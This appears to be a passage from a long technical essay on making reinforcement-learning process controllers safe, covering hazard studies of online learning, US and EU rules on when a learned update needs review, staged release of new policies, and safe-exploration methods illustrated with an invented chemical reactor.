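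The answers may also show what the developers don't know. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents 17 review questions, which three practitioners applied to drones and small ground vehicles. One practitioner could not fully answer the question about how the system detects conditions outside its training. After an answer like that in a hazard study, the team would know not to count on the controller to recognise an unfamiliar state, and would have to rely on simple suspension conditions and the trip.

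Primatech recommends that the study team include a control systems engineer who knows the instruments, alarms and interlocks in detail. A study of this reactor would also need someone who knows the learning program. Otherwise the team could list "update learned from bad data" as a deviation, but nobody could say which data the program rejects.

### Few published analyses address live learning

Researchers have published several hazard analyses of controllers trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all of which examine a policy that has finished training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. Most of these systems are vehicles, ships and robots, and none is a process plant. Twenty-nine of the papers model only the system in operation, without the development process that produced its learned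 parts.

Qi and colleagues extend the method to development and apply it to an automatic braking system that uses reinforcement learning. They list the conflict between exploring and using what the program has already learned as a possible cause of error, and recommend ε-greedy exploration, which takes some actions at random, as a remedy. That makes sense in a training simulator, but for a car in traffic or a reactor in service, a hazard study would have to record the random actions as a cause of deviations.

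*RL-STPA* tested a trained drone policy in simulation and used the results to set operating limits. The drone avoided an obstacle in 95% of runs in a 4.5 m/s wind but in only 55% at 9 m/s, so the paper judged it safe only up to 4.5 m/s. Such a limit applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. The paper leaves online adaptation, including limits that change during operation, to future work.

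Other analyses stop at a similar point. Imrie and colleagues only briefly mention further learning on the physical system, as fine-tuning after simulation. The underwater vehicle in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* uses reinforcement learning to plan its motion, but the published analysis covers only the object-recognition component. Plant owners rarely publish their hazard studies, so some unpublished studies may go further.

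In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) start from a system that keeps learning in use. They argue that safety engineers can no longer rely on a prediction made before release, because the program may later make different decisions. They outline a safety argument based on four claims: the present configuration is safe, the system can change its configuration safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it cannot make such a change safely, and the fail-safe state is safe. A change of configuration is safe if it introduces no new hazardous behaviour.

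This is a structure for an argument, not a hazard analysis. Bragg and Habli treat the evidence for the last three claims as outside the paper's scope. For the invented reactor, the second claim alone would require evidence that no update can reverse the cooling response or carry over the effects of a stuck sensor.

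## When does a learned update need a new safety review?

Process safety rules require a plant's owner to review a modification before making it, a procedure called management of change. When a controller updates itself by learning, the owner must first decide whether the update counts as a modification.

### The American rule and its exemption

In the United States, 29 CFR 1910.119(l) applies to processes that hold more than set quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memo from the enforcement director of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists the kinds of change the rule covers: process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before making such a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, the time it needs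 and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up and update the plant's safety information.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A technician can swap the cooling valve for another of the same size, material and flow characteristic without a review. OSHA (2006) confirms the exemption in a letter and judges later changes against the original design and its intent.

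The contents of the design specification determine whether new policy parameters can be a replacement in kind. The table applies two readings of the rule to the invented reactor. The reactor's approved action limits keep the cooling valve between 20% and 90% open and let it close by at most 1 percentage point a minute.

| Update | If every update is a change | If the approved design includes bounded learning |
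|---|---|---|
| New parameters, same action limits | Review before release | No new review if the update passes the agreed tests |
| New parameters, wider action limits | Review before release | Review before release |
| Continuous updating | Review before every update, which is impracticable | One review of the learning procedure, then checks that it stays within its bounds |

Wider limits need a review because they alter the specification itself. Narrower limits can need one too. For example, lowering the cooling valve's maximum opening from 90% to 70% takes away cooling that the reactor may need on a hot day.

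The argument for treating every update as a change is that action limits do not determine what a policy does. A valve's specification largely fixes its behaviour, but two policies with the same limits can respond to a hot reactor in opposite ways. If the valve normally sits 40% open and a new policy closes it to 20% at the permitted rate, the policy stays within every limit, yet the temperature in the simple reactor model passes the 105 °C trip setting in about 45 minutes. If "a neural network with these limits" were a sufficient specification, almost any policy would count as a replacement in kind.

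Ordinary controllers already change within an approved design. A PID controller's accumulated error changes every second, and some controllers switch between stored settings as the load varies. Nobody reviews each of these changes, because the study team accepted the mechanism that produces them. An owner could describe a learning procedure in the same way, with limits on what it may change, how fast, and from which data. An update within those limits would be part of the design intent that OSHA uses as its baseline.

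The comparison with a PID controller is only partly fair, because engineers can calculate a PID controller's valve position for any accumulated error but can't list every policy that a learning program might produce. The second reading therefore seems defensible only if the hazard study's conclusions hold for every policy the procedure permits. Action limits alone don't ensure this, but a limit on how far the valve position may depart from that of the reviewed policy could.

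Suppose the reviewed policy opens the valve by 2 points per degree above 85 °C, and an update may change the opening by at most 3 points at any reading. In the earlier warm-feed example, the reactor settles at 91 °C under the reviewed policy. Under the worst permitted policy, which always opens the valve by 3 points less, it settles at 92.2 °C, still below the alarm. The team can examine that case once. But the program must measure the 3 points from the reviewed policy, not the latest version. Otherwise ten updates could reduce the opening by 30 points, and the same warm feed would take the reactor to 103 °C.

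Some updates would instead need a review because of other changes they lead to. Fairfax explains that a budget cut is not itself one of the listed changes, but it triggers the procedure if it leads a plant to test its equipment less often. Similarly, if a new policy runs the reactor hotter and the owner raises the alarm setting to suit it, the new setting needs a review even if the policy does not.

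Neither OSHA document is a ruling on learned updates. Fairfax does not mention software, and the 2006 letter answers questions from a consultant whose clients mostly run ammonia refrigeration systems. An owner can ask OSHA for an interpretation, but the consultant waited from August 2004 to July 2006 for his reply, long enough for a controller that updated daily to go through nearly 700 versions.

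The choice of reading also affects how many records a plant keeps. OSHA expects employers to keep equipment-change documents for the life of the process. If each daily update counted as an equipment change, a plant would accumulate 7,300 sets of documents in 20 years.

### Learning after sale under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules on continued learning, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it or putting it into service. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, summarises the Article 3(23) definition of this term as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies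 the intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which explains this rule for systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, adds that the assessment must have examined the changes.

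This is close to the second reading of the American rule. A provider cannot know what a controller will learn from next year's data, so in practice it would have to define the learning procedure and its bounds. CERRE reads the exemption as covering online learning only within the limits of the original risk assessment.

CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define that first assessment, and a broad definition lets them avoid later assessments. A vendor therefore has a reason to declare wide learning limits. For the reactor, the assessor should ask for evidence about the worst policy those limits allow, which may persuade the vendor to narrow them.

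When a change does require a new assessment, EU product guidance cited by CERRE lets the provider skip repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. This helps less with a neural policy than with a machine part, because it is hard to show that an update has not affected, for example, how the policy handles start-up.

Updating one system can also cause problems in another that hasn't changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program's risk scores feed two others. A planned update makes the first program more accurate but also shifts its scores, so the other two may receive inputs outside the range their developers tested. In a process plant, an upstream controller might learn to send warmer feed to a reactor whose controller has a fixed policy. Each controller could be within its approved limits even though the combination was new.

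Article 15(4) also requires developers of high-risk systems that learn in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loop. A learning controller has this loop by design, because it trains on data that its own valve moves produced. If faulty sensor readings have led it to avoid a valve position, it will collect no new data there to correct the mistake.

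The duties fall mainly on the provider, but a plant owner who substantially modifies a high-risk controller becomes its provider under the Act. An owner who retrains a purchased controller beyond the vendor's declared limits could therefore become responsible for the assessment.

### Would an energy-saving controller count as high-risk?

Many learned controllers are designed to save steam or electricity, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the Act treats them. The Act already defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The amendment keeps both parts of this definition but specifies that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety.

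A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if the vendor describes it as an energy saver.

A controller that trims fan speeds in an office building would probably fall outside the definition. The invented reactor's controller is a harder case, even if its reward includes only energy and production, because the hazard study lists its failure as a cause of runaway. That points to Article 6(1b). The owner could argue that the separate trip and relief valve prevent a controller failure from endangering anyone. But those layers can fail too, and to make this argument the owner would have to show that the controller does not wear them out with frequent demands.

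Under the EU AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if it meets the conditions of Article 6(1) or Article 6(2). Article 6(1) covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product must have a third-party assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller in a drinking-water plant could therefore qualify under Annex III more easily than one in a chemical reactor. A controller that an owner adds to an existing reactor may not qualify under either article, however dangerous its failure would be. Management of change would still apply to it where national process safety rules require it.

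The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The European Union postponed the general starting date of 2 August 2026 because standards and national assessment arrangements were late. It also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where machinery law will contain most of the requirements. New rules for AI in machinery are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

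These requirements apply to a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether months of online learning could count as such a change. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

### Advice from the security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives more practical, voluntary guidance. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

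CISA and its partners use "drift" for a model's loss of accuracy when it receives data that its original training did not represent, for instance after a change to the production process. Unlike an online learner's parameter drift, this can happen to a frozen policy. The agencies advise owners to set safe operating bounds that reveal drift and harmful model changes, and to keep a known good state they can restore the system to.

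They recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic non-production systems that include real hardware. The system should enter production only after sufficient testing there, and testing should continue in production. Owners should also define thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system.

In the most relevant passage, the agencies warn that when AI is actively updating control logic, problems can escalate before operators notice. They recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene. On the reactor, a second temperature sensor could stop an update if its reading differs from the first sensor's by more than 1 °C, and an engineer would have to clear the stop.

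The agencies also advise owners to keep updating their models with new plant data and to validate models in simulation before deployment. Periodic releases make it easier to do both than a policy that changes every minute. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so an owner has to decide how much evidence is enough for a particular update.

### A statistical gate for new policies

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that makes this decision. For each trained policy, the program recommends deployment, rejects the policy, or abstains and leaves a conventional controller in charge.

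The program first tests the policy in a simulator under varying disturbances, such as sensor noise, delay and drift. Each simulated run receives a score

f = 1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·c + 0.2·r),

where v is the rate of limit violations, c measures the worst outcomes and r is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if f is below 0.8. The program concentrates its tests near the boundary between passing and failing, particularly in conditions that the plant is likely to meet. This search took 152 simulated runs, compared with 185 for the most economical alternative.

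A neural network uses the results to estimate the risk p that the policy is unsafe. "Unsafe" here means failing in more than 5% of a specified mix of operating conditions, of which 70% are normal and 30% stressful. Because the network may underestimate the risk, Jang and colleagues check it against 500 other policies whose status they have established in separate simulations. They choose a margin q large enough to cover the underestimate for about 90% of those policies. The decision is then

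deploy if p + q ≤ 0.05;
reject if p > 0.05;
abstain otherwise.

With a margin of 0.02, the program would deploy a policy with an estimated risk of 0.01, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.20.

Jang and colleagues tested their program in simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant. They found that 4.4% of the policies it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the other methods. They call this the false-go rate. The program reached a definite decision, either to deploy or to reject, on 88.6% of policies, a figure they call coverage. When they adjusted the methods to the same 85% coverage, the gap narrowed, with false-go rates of 4.8% for their program and 7.2% for the comparison method.

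The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It ensures only that, on average, at most 10% of all candidates will be both unsafe and deployed. If the program deployed 40 of 100 candidates and ten of those 40 were unsafe, a quarter of the deployed policies would be unsafe, but the guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee also assumes that the policies are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Jang and colleagues approximated this by training about 500 policies independently, from 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. Successive versions of an online learner do not fit the assumption, because each version starts from the previous one's parameters and learns from data that the previous one helped to produce, perhaps on a plant that has since changed. Jang and colleagues list non-stationary training as a violation.

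They also list selection bias. Engineers who retrain a rejected policy until one version passes would select for policies that pass the test without being good, as well as for good ones. An owner could come closer to meeting the assumption by training each candidate from scratch and recording every attempt, but the guarantee would still apply only to a simulator.

The results also weaken when operating conditions change. When conditions differed by 10% from those the program was prepared for, the false-go rate rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration lowered the 19.4% rate to 9.2%. This is a problem for a learning controller because an owner has the most reason to update its policy when the plant has changed.

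Even the 4.4% rate would be high for frequent updates. A plant that released one approved policy a day would put about 16 unsafe ones into service a year, while a plant that released one a month would put about one into service every two years. The score also needs adapting to a reactor, because a policy could violate its limits 30% of the time and still pass if the other two terms were small. A reactor team would do better to count any run that reaches 105 °C as a failure, whatever its score.

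The program is therefore more useful for finding bad candidates than for proving that a candidate is safe. Jang and colleagues recommend combining it with recalibration, checks on the simulator's accuracy, and shadow running, in which a policy receives live data but does not control the plant.

### Releasing an update in stages

A workable procedure for the invented reactor would keep learning separate from control. The learning program trains on a copy of the plant data while a frozen policy runs the reactor. At regular intervals, such as once a month, engineers freeze a candidate policy and store its parameters, input scaling and action limits as one package. They give the package a digital fingerprint so they can later confirm that they are installing the version they tested.

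Engineers next run replay tests, comparing the candidate's valve positions with the current policy's on stored readings, including past start-ups, sensor faults and hot afternoons. If the positions differ by more than the agreed 3 points, or the candidate ever cools less when the temperature rises, the engineers send the candidate back for retraining or refer it to the hazard study team.

Replay shows what the candidate would have done, but not how the reactor would have responded. If the old policy opened the valve to 40% and the candidate would have opened it to 30%, the next recorded temperature still reflects the 40% opening. Engineers therefore need a simulator to test the consequences, with some runs starting at 93 °C and others with warm feed. They should also check the simulator against recent plant data, since a model of a clean jacket would make the candidate look better than it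 would perform with a fouled one.

A candidate that passes can run in shadow. This finds problems that stored data may hide, such as a missing signal or a calculation that finishes too late. A shadow run during quiet operation is a weak test of the policy itself. Suppose the current policy opens the valve by 2 points per degree and the candidate by 0.5. On a calm day, when the temperature typically varies by 0.23 °C, their requests differ by about a third of a point. When warm feed takes the reactor to 91 °C, they differ by 9 points. The shadow period should therefore last until the plant has been through every condition on an agreed list, however many days that takes.

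Shadow running has the same weakness as replay, because the current policy still determines what happens next. The candidate's effect on the plant is first tested during its first hours in control. Engineers can reduce the risk by starting in steady conditions, with an operator watching, and by keeping the candidate's requests within 1 point of the old policy's at first. The ENEOS team took a comparable intermediate step by having operators enter the policy's recommendations by hand.

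A named person who did not train the candidate should authorise that trial before it begins. The five considerations in the American rule are a reasonable template for the decision, even if the owner believes the update falls within the approved design. The technical basis would be the reason for the update and the test results, and the time period would be the length of the trial. The operators on every shift should know which version is running, how its behaviour differs and how to turn it off.

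The authorisation should also cover rollback, so that restoring an old policy does not require a new review. Engineers could specify that control returns to a conventional PID controller if the temperature reaches 92 °C, the two temperature sensors disagree or the candidate repeatedly reaches its limits. They can then restore the previous policy once they have checked that it still suits the plant.

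Plant staff should rehearse the switch from the learned policy to PID control before each release and again during the trial. A rehearsal could reveal that the valve jumps at the changeover, or that the operators on one shift have never run the reactor without the learned policy.

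## Can a controller learn with fewer or safer experiments?

A controller can learn from a simulator or from old plant records without experimenting on the plant. If it still performs badly, engineers can let it adjust a few settings of a conventional controller, or let it experiment on the plant in small steps, starting from conditions they already trust. Researchers have proposed all of these methods for process plants, but nearly all of their tests were in simulation.

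### Learning from simulators and old records

Training in a simulator, as Yokogawa did for the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, needs no experiments on the plant. But training favours any policy that scores well, including one that succeeds only because of an error in the simulator. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that detailed simulators are also expensive to build and often too slow for training. They prefer offline reinforcement learning, which uses only stored plant data.

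Offline learning tends to misjudge actions that are missing from the records. Q-learning moves its cost estimate towards

φₜ + γ·minᵤ Q(xₜ₊₁, u),

and the minimum covers every permitted valve opening, including those nobody has used. Suppose that whenever the reactor was at 88 °C, the valve was between 40% and 60% open, and the cost fell from 10 at 60% to 8 at 40% because the plant used less water. A network that extends this trend gives an opening of 10% a cost of 5, although the reactor would overheat there. The minimum picks out that figure, and because an offline program never tries the action, nothing corrects the error.

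Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by imitating the recorded actions and ignoring their cost, but it also imitates bad habits. Implicit Q-learning keeps the cost and replaces the minimum with a value V that the program learns only from recorded actions:

φₜ + γ·V(xₜ₊₁).

V is weighted towards the better actions in the records. Durkin and colleagues give actions that did better than V nine times the weight of actions that did worse. If the records contain two equally common actions with costs of 10 and 20, V is 11 instead of the average of 15, which is close to the best recorded cost but not below it.

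### Correcting an offline policy as it runs

Durkin and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated stirred reactor that makes a polymer and gives off heat. The policy sets the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction, and the coolant temperature every 30 minutes. The records came from 100 conventional controllers with randomly chosen tunings, each running for 100 hours in each of three situations: start-up and two changes of product grade. On a scale where the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best 100, the conventional controllers averaged 44.5, behaviour cloning 39.5 and implicit Q-learning 92.0.

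They then added a correction that acts after the policy has chosen an action. A second network estimates a cost c for each action, and the program shifts the action downhill:

u ← u − η·∇ᵤ c(x, u).

In an ordinary network, the downhill direction may lead to a false minimum. Durkin and colleagues restrict the network's weights so that c is convex (bowl-shaped) in the action and has no false minima. The correction raised the cloned policy's average to 71.3 and left implicit Q-learning's almost unchanged at 92.3. During start-up, it lowered implicit Q-learning's average from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1, which may be a good trade-off on a plant.

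The correction that Durkin and colleagues call a safety layer is designed to bring temperature and polymer concentration closer to their setpoints. It contains no temperature limit, and they report scores rather than counts of violated limits. With the correction, the cloned policy reached its concentration target faster but overshot more. The reward penalizes runaway only once the temperature error reaches 50 K, but the simulated reactor can run away at about 365 K, which is 10 to 15 K above its setpoints.

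A convex function has only one lowest point, but that point may be in the wrong place. The convex network was less accurate than an ordinary one, with an average error of 2.20 against 0.47, although it gave steadier corrections and lower costs when it helped control the reactor. The policy and the correction are learned from the same records, so for a valve position that nobody has tried, the correction is based on no more evidence than the policy.

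The records in this test were unusually informative. They covered 10,000 hours for each situation and came from controllers whose gains varied tenfold, including some aggressive enough to risk a runaway. A real plant usually has years of data from one tuning, and its operators have worked hard to avoid near misses.

### Tuning the recipe instead of every move

Giving the program less to learn also reduces the probing. Many batch plants follow an operating recipe, a sequence of steps such as "raise the feed at this rate until the vessel holds this much", while simple controllers track the setpoints. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) keeps this structure and uses reinforcement learning to choose the numbers. Its recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 numbers, including feed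 rates, temperature setpoints and controller gains. The policy chooses the numbers for each phase based on the reactor's state when the phase begins.

Brandner and Lucia trained three versions with different objectives, and none violated a limit in 50 test batches. All three finished more than an hour sooner on average than a fixed recipe. Model predictive control was faster still, but it had an exact model of the reactor. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 policies that controlled the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 of them finished all 50 batches, and the best of these violated limits in 1.54% of the states it visited.

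Even after 50 batches without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 6% per batch, by the rule of three applied earlier to the Yokkaichi column. The stronger argument for recipes is that people can check them. A hazard study team can set a range for each of the 14 numbers and consider what would happen at either end. Engineers could also simulate a batch for each of the 16,384 combinations of these extremes.

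Training took up to 40,000 steps to level off. If each step sets one number, that is about 2,900 batches, far too many to run on a real reactor. Learning a recipe on a live plant would have to start with a good simulated policy, or with something as simple as the four PID parameters that Lawrence and colleagues tuned on their water tank.

### Adding a correction to a conventional controller

A residual policy leaves the conventional controller in place and learns an addition to its output:

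u = u_PID + u_learned.

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, combined a learned controller with a PID controller on one feed valve in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They trained the policy on a 65% disturbance to the feed and tested it on an unseen 70% disturbance. The learned controller alone could not restore normal flow after the 70% disturbance. The combined controller scored −6.25, compared with −23.54 for the PID controller alone, where zero means no setpoint error.

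In the 65% test, the PID controller's contribution fell to zero once the two had settled, so the learned part supplied the entire control signal. To keep the conventional controller in charge, engineers would have to limit how much the learned part can add, for example to 3 points of valve opening.

A harder test used all 41 of the plant's measurements. The best version added its correction only when a statistical model detected an abnormal state. It scored −14,274 against −14,942 for the PID controller, an improvement of about 4%. A version with the same training but an always-active correction scored −17,188, worse than the PID controller alone. Abbas and colleagues report setpoint errors but not how often the plant broke a limit.

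A controller that learns only about abnormal states has less to learn, but on a live plant its experiments would be concentrated where the safety margins are smallest. The suspension conditions suggested earlier for the invented reactor would prevent such experiments, because they stop all probing outside 83–88 °C. An owner could keep those conditions by training the correction for abnormal states in a simulator and freezing it before use.

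### Expanding from a known safe region

When records and simulators are not enough, the controller has to experiment on the plant. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) describe how it might do this safely, using a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. Burning more fuel gives more power but also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. They call a step fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid a fatal step. A state is critical if such a policy exists but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.

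The turbine's equations show why the current reward is a poor guide to these states. Fuel runs from 0 to 1 and can change by 0.05 a step, and the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level at each step. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 2, the reward is 3.1, far above the fatal threshold of −1, but damage is already unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming keeps growing and the reward is −3.1 at the fourth step.

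Hans and colleagues combine three parts to avoid such states. A safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow an action if a backup policy then took over. The backup policy, which can be the plant's existing controller if that is safe, returns the plant to familiar conditions. The program explores in levels, trying every apparently safe action near the starting point before moving further out.

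Hans and colleagues ran two experiments, and neither produced a fatal step. The policies they derived from the data earned average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, compared with 1.166 for the calculated optimum, the only benchmark. In the second experiment, the backup policy came from 324 recorded steps and was less capable, so the program classified more actions as unsafe and explored a smaller area. The turbine had two state variables, three possible actions and no random disturbances. They left open how to handle systems with many variables, and how to handle errors in the safety function, which has to estimate the safety of actions the program has not yet tried.

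Later methods estimate how uncertain that judgement is. Many use a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The standard deviation is small near past data and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm of this kind, starts from settings that engineers know to be safe. In its basic form, it adds a new setting s′ only if a tested setting s satisfies

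U(s) + L·|s′ − s| ≤ limit,

where U is a cautious upper estimate of the result at s and L is the steepest change that engineers consider possible.

Suppose the invented reactor's exploration limit is 92 °C and engineers are confident that closing the cooling valve by 1 point never raises the settled temperature by more than 2 °C. With the valve at 40%, the upper estimate is 86 °C, so the controller may close it by up to 3 points. If the upper estimate at 37% turns out to be 89 °C, only 3 °C of margin remains, and the next move can be at most 1.5 points.

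Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tested a similar idea on physical equipment, the thermal management system of a battery-electric vehicle on a test bench. A Gaussian process picks the direction of the next setpoint change, and a barrier function limits its size. If h is the distance to the limit, the step is inversely proportional to

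B = −(1/ζ)·log( γh / (1 + γh) ),

where γ and ζ are tuning constants. With γ = 1, a step taken 1 °C from the limit is about a seventh as large as one taken 10 °C away. In simulation the method respected the limit and needed 28% less experiment time than random exploration. On the test bench it came within 2% of the best possible efficiency while, as Garg and colleagues put it, "effectively dealing with the safety constraints".

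The method needs a safe starting setpoint and a working feedback controller. It also assumes that one setpoint does not affect later operating conditions. This assumption is reasonable for a cooling circuit that settles after each change, but in a batch reactor an early feed decision determines how much unreacted material is present hours later.

Savage, Zhang and colleagues, in *Model-free safe reinforcement learning for chemical processes using Gaussian processes*, deal with a batch directly. Their simulated reactor makes ten decisions in four hours about feed and heating, and must stay below 420 K and 800 litres. In the cost form used earlier, the program chooses the action with the lowest value of

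Q − β·s_Q + ω·max(0, g + s_g),

with one such penalty for each limit. The first two terms are the optimistic rule described earlier, in which an uncertain cost (a large s_Q) makes an action more attractive. In the third, g is the predicted excess over the limit and s_g is its standard deviation, so uncertainty about the limit counts against an action. If the prediction sits exactly one standard deviation below the limit, the action carries no penalty, yet a Gaussian error would still break the limit 16% of the time.

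The program's 20 initial batches used settings spread across the whole permitted range, before it had any model of the limits. After 100 more batches of learning, it had found a productive policy. But the average temperature over the last 50 batches rose slightly above the 420 K limit towards the end of the batch. If the variation was roughly symmetrical, more than half of those batches were over the limit at that point. Savage and colleagues expect better tuning to remove this "small infraction". They did not compare the result with another controller.

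### Training with a permitted rate of violations

Chance-constrained training sets the acceptable rate in advance. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, require

P( x₀, x₁, …, x_T are all within limits ) ≥ 1 − α.

This covers the whole batch, which is stricter than applying the same probability to each step. If a batch has 12 steps and each independently breaks a limit 1% of the time, about 11% of batches will break at least one.

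A policy can meet the requirement by aiming short of the limit. Mowbray and colleagues split α equally among the limits, giving each a share ι, and require the average prediction to stay below its limit by a margin

ε = ξ·√((1 − ι)/ι)·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the constrained quantity. With α at 0.1% and three limits, ι is 0.033% and the square root is about 55. If the reactor's temperature had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the full margin would be 27 °C, so a reactor with a limit of 95 °C would have to average 68 °C or less.

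The margin is so large because the inequality behind it holds for any distribution with that standard deviation. A Gaussian distribution would need only 3.4 standard deviations, or 1.7 °C. Mowbray and colleagues therefore scale the margin by a multiplier ξ between 0 and 1, chosen to give the desired rate in simulated runs. When ξ is below 1, the inequality no longer guarantees that rate, and the evidence for safety comes from the simulated runs. During training, they also penalise actions where the model is uncertain, which keeps the policy close to the data.

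In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues take the margin directly from simulated batches. If the 99th percentile temperature exceeds the limit by 1 °C, for example, they give the policy a tighter limit, adjusting it until the 99th percentile falls within the original one. A separate network predicts the worst violation in the rest of the batch, so the policy can avoid actions whose harm appears only later.

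Both studies simulate microorganisms that grow under light and make a valuable pigment. The controllers set the light and the nitrate feed, and the limits apply to nitrate and the ratio of product to biomass. The scores in the table can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Controller | Batches that broke a limit | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowbray and colleagues | Learned policy with margin | None of 500 | 15.23 |
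| Mowbray and colleagues | Model predictive control | 85% | 11.58 |
| Mowbray and colleagues | Inputs optimised in advance | 93–95% | 16.6–16.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Learned policy with margin | 1% | 0.166 |
| Pan and colleagues | Learned policy without margin | 82% | 0.169 |
| Pan and colleagues | Model predictive control | 53% | 0.168 |

The margin reduced production only slightly and removed nearly all the violations. The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the predictive controllers ignored uncertainty and had no margin. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not represent the best current methods, which also allow for uncertainty. In the study by Pan and colleagues, the learned policy without a margin did worse than predictive control.

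The permitted rate also applies only to the finished policy. Mowbray and colleagues built their model from 32 simulated batches that covered the full range of light and feed. Running those batches one after another on a real plant would take 192 days, with no chance constraint to limit violations. Pan and colleagues trained on 200,000 simulated ten-day batches, equivalent to about 5,500 years of production in a single vessel.

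### Is one bad batch in a hundred acceptable?

A small risk of exceeding the limit may well be acceptable for nitrate, but for a reactor's temperature it depends on how many batches the plant runs and what happens when one exceeds the limit.

Suppose the invented reactor ran 300 batches a year and the constrained limit were the 105 °C trip setting. If 1% of batches exceeded that limit, there would be three demands on the trip each year. With the trip from the earlier frequency calculation, this would lead to about one accident every 73 years, compared with one every 1,000 years from ordinary controller failures.

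The owner can work backwards from the plant's risk target instead:

α ≤ permitted demands per year / batches per year.

To match the ordinary controller's one demand in ten years, α would have to be 1 in 3,000 batches, or 0.033%. The 0.1% that Mowbray and colleagues used is three times as high. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets the 0.033% target would take 9,000 batches, or 30 years of production, without a violation. A simulator could run them in days, but the result would depend on how well the simulator represents a reactor close to runaway.

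Engineers could set the constrained limit at 92 °C instead, so that most violations would be harmless. But it would be hard to know how many would go on to reach 105 °C. Normal variation would almost never take the reactor that far, but the temperature no longer follows normal variation once the reactor has begun to run away.

### The model is weakest where experiments teach most

A simple heat balance shows how abruptly a reactor can change. Suppose the jacket water is at 70 °C, the reactor settles at 85 °C, and heat release doubles about every 14 °C. A controller reduces the jacket's cooling capacity in steps of 1% of its original value and lets the temperature settle after each step.

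| Cooling capacity | Settled temperature |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0 °C |
| 99% | 85.7 °C |
| 98% | 86.5 °C |
| 97% | 87.7 °C |
| 96% | None; the reaction runs away |

A smooth curve through the first four temperatures predicts about 89.5 °C for the fifth. A Gaussian process that assumes similar smoothness would predict much the same, with a modest standard deviation because the new setting is so close to the old ones. The standard deviation reflects the distance from past data and the smoothness engineers assumed, so it does not show that the heat balance is about to lose its solution. SafeOpt's rule fails in the same way if engineers choose L from the earlier, gentler steps.

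The fifth step would also be the most informative, because it would show where safe operation ends. A program that penalises uncertainty, like that of Mowbray and colleagues, avoids that limit and learns nothing about it. The program of Savage and colleagues favours the step unless its separate model of the limits rules it out, and that model relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

Engineers can reduce the danger by building the heat balance into the model, so that the learning program estimates only a few physical quantities. They can also watch how long the reactor takes to settle. In this example, settling takes more than twice as long at 97% as at 100%, which is a clear reason to stop before the next step even though the temperature is still below 88 °C.

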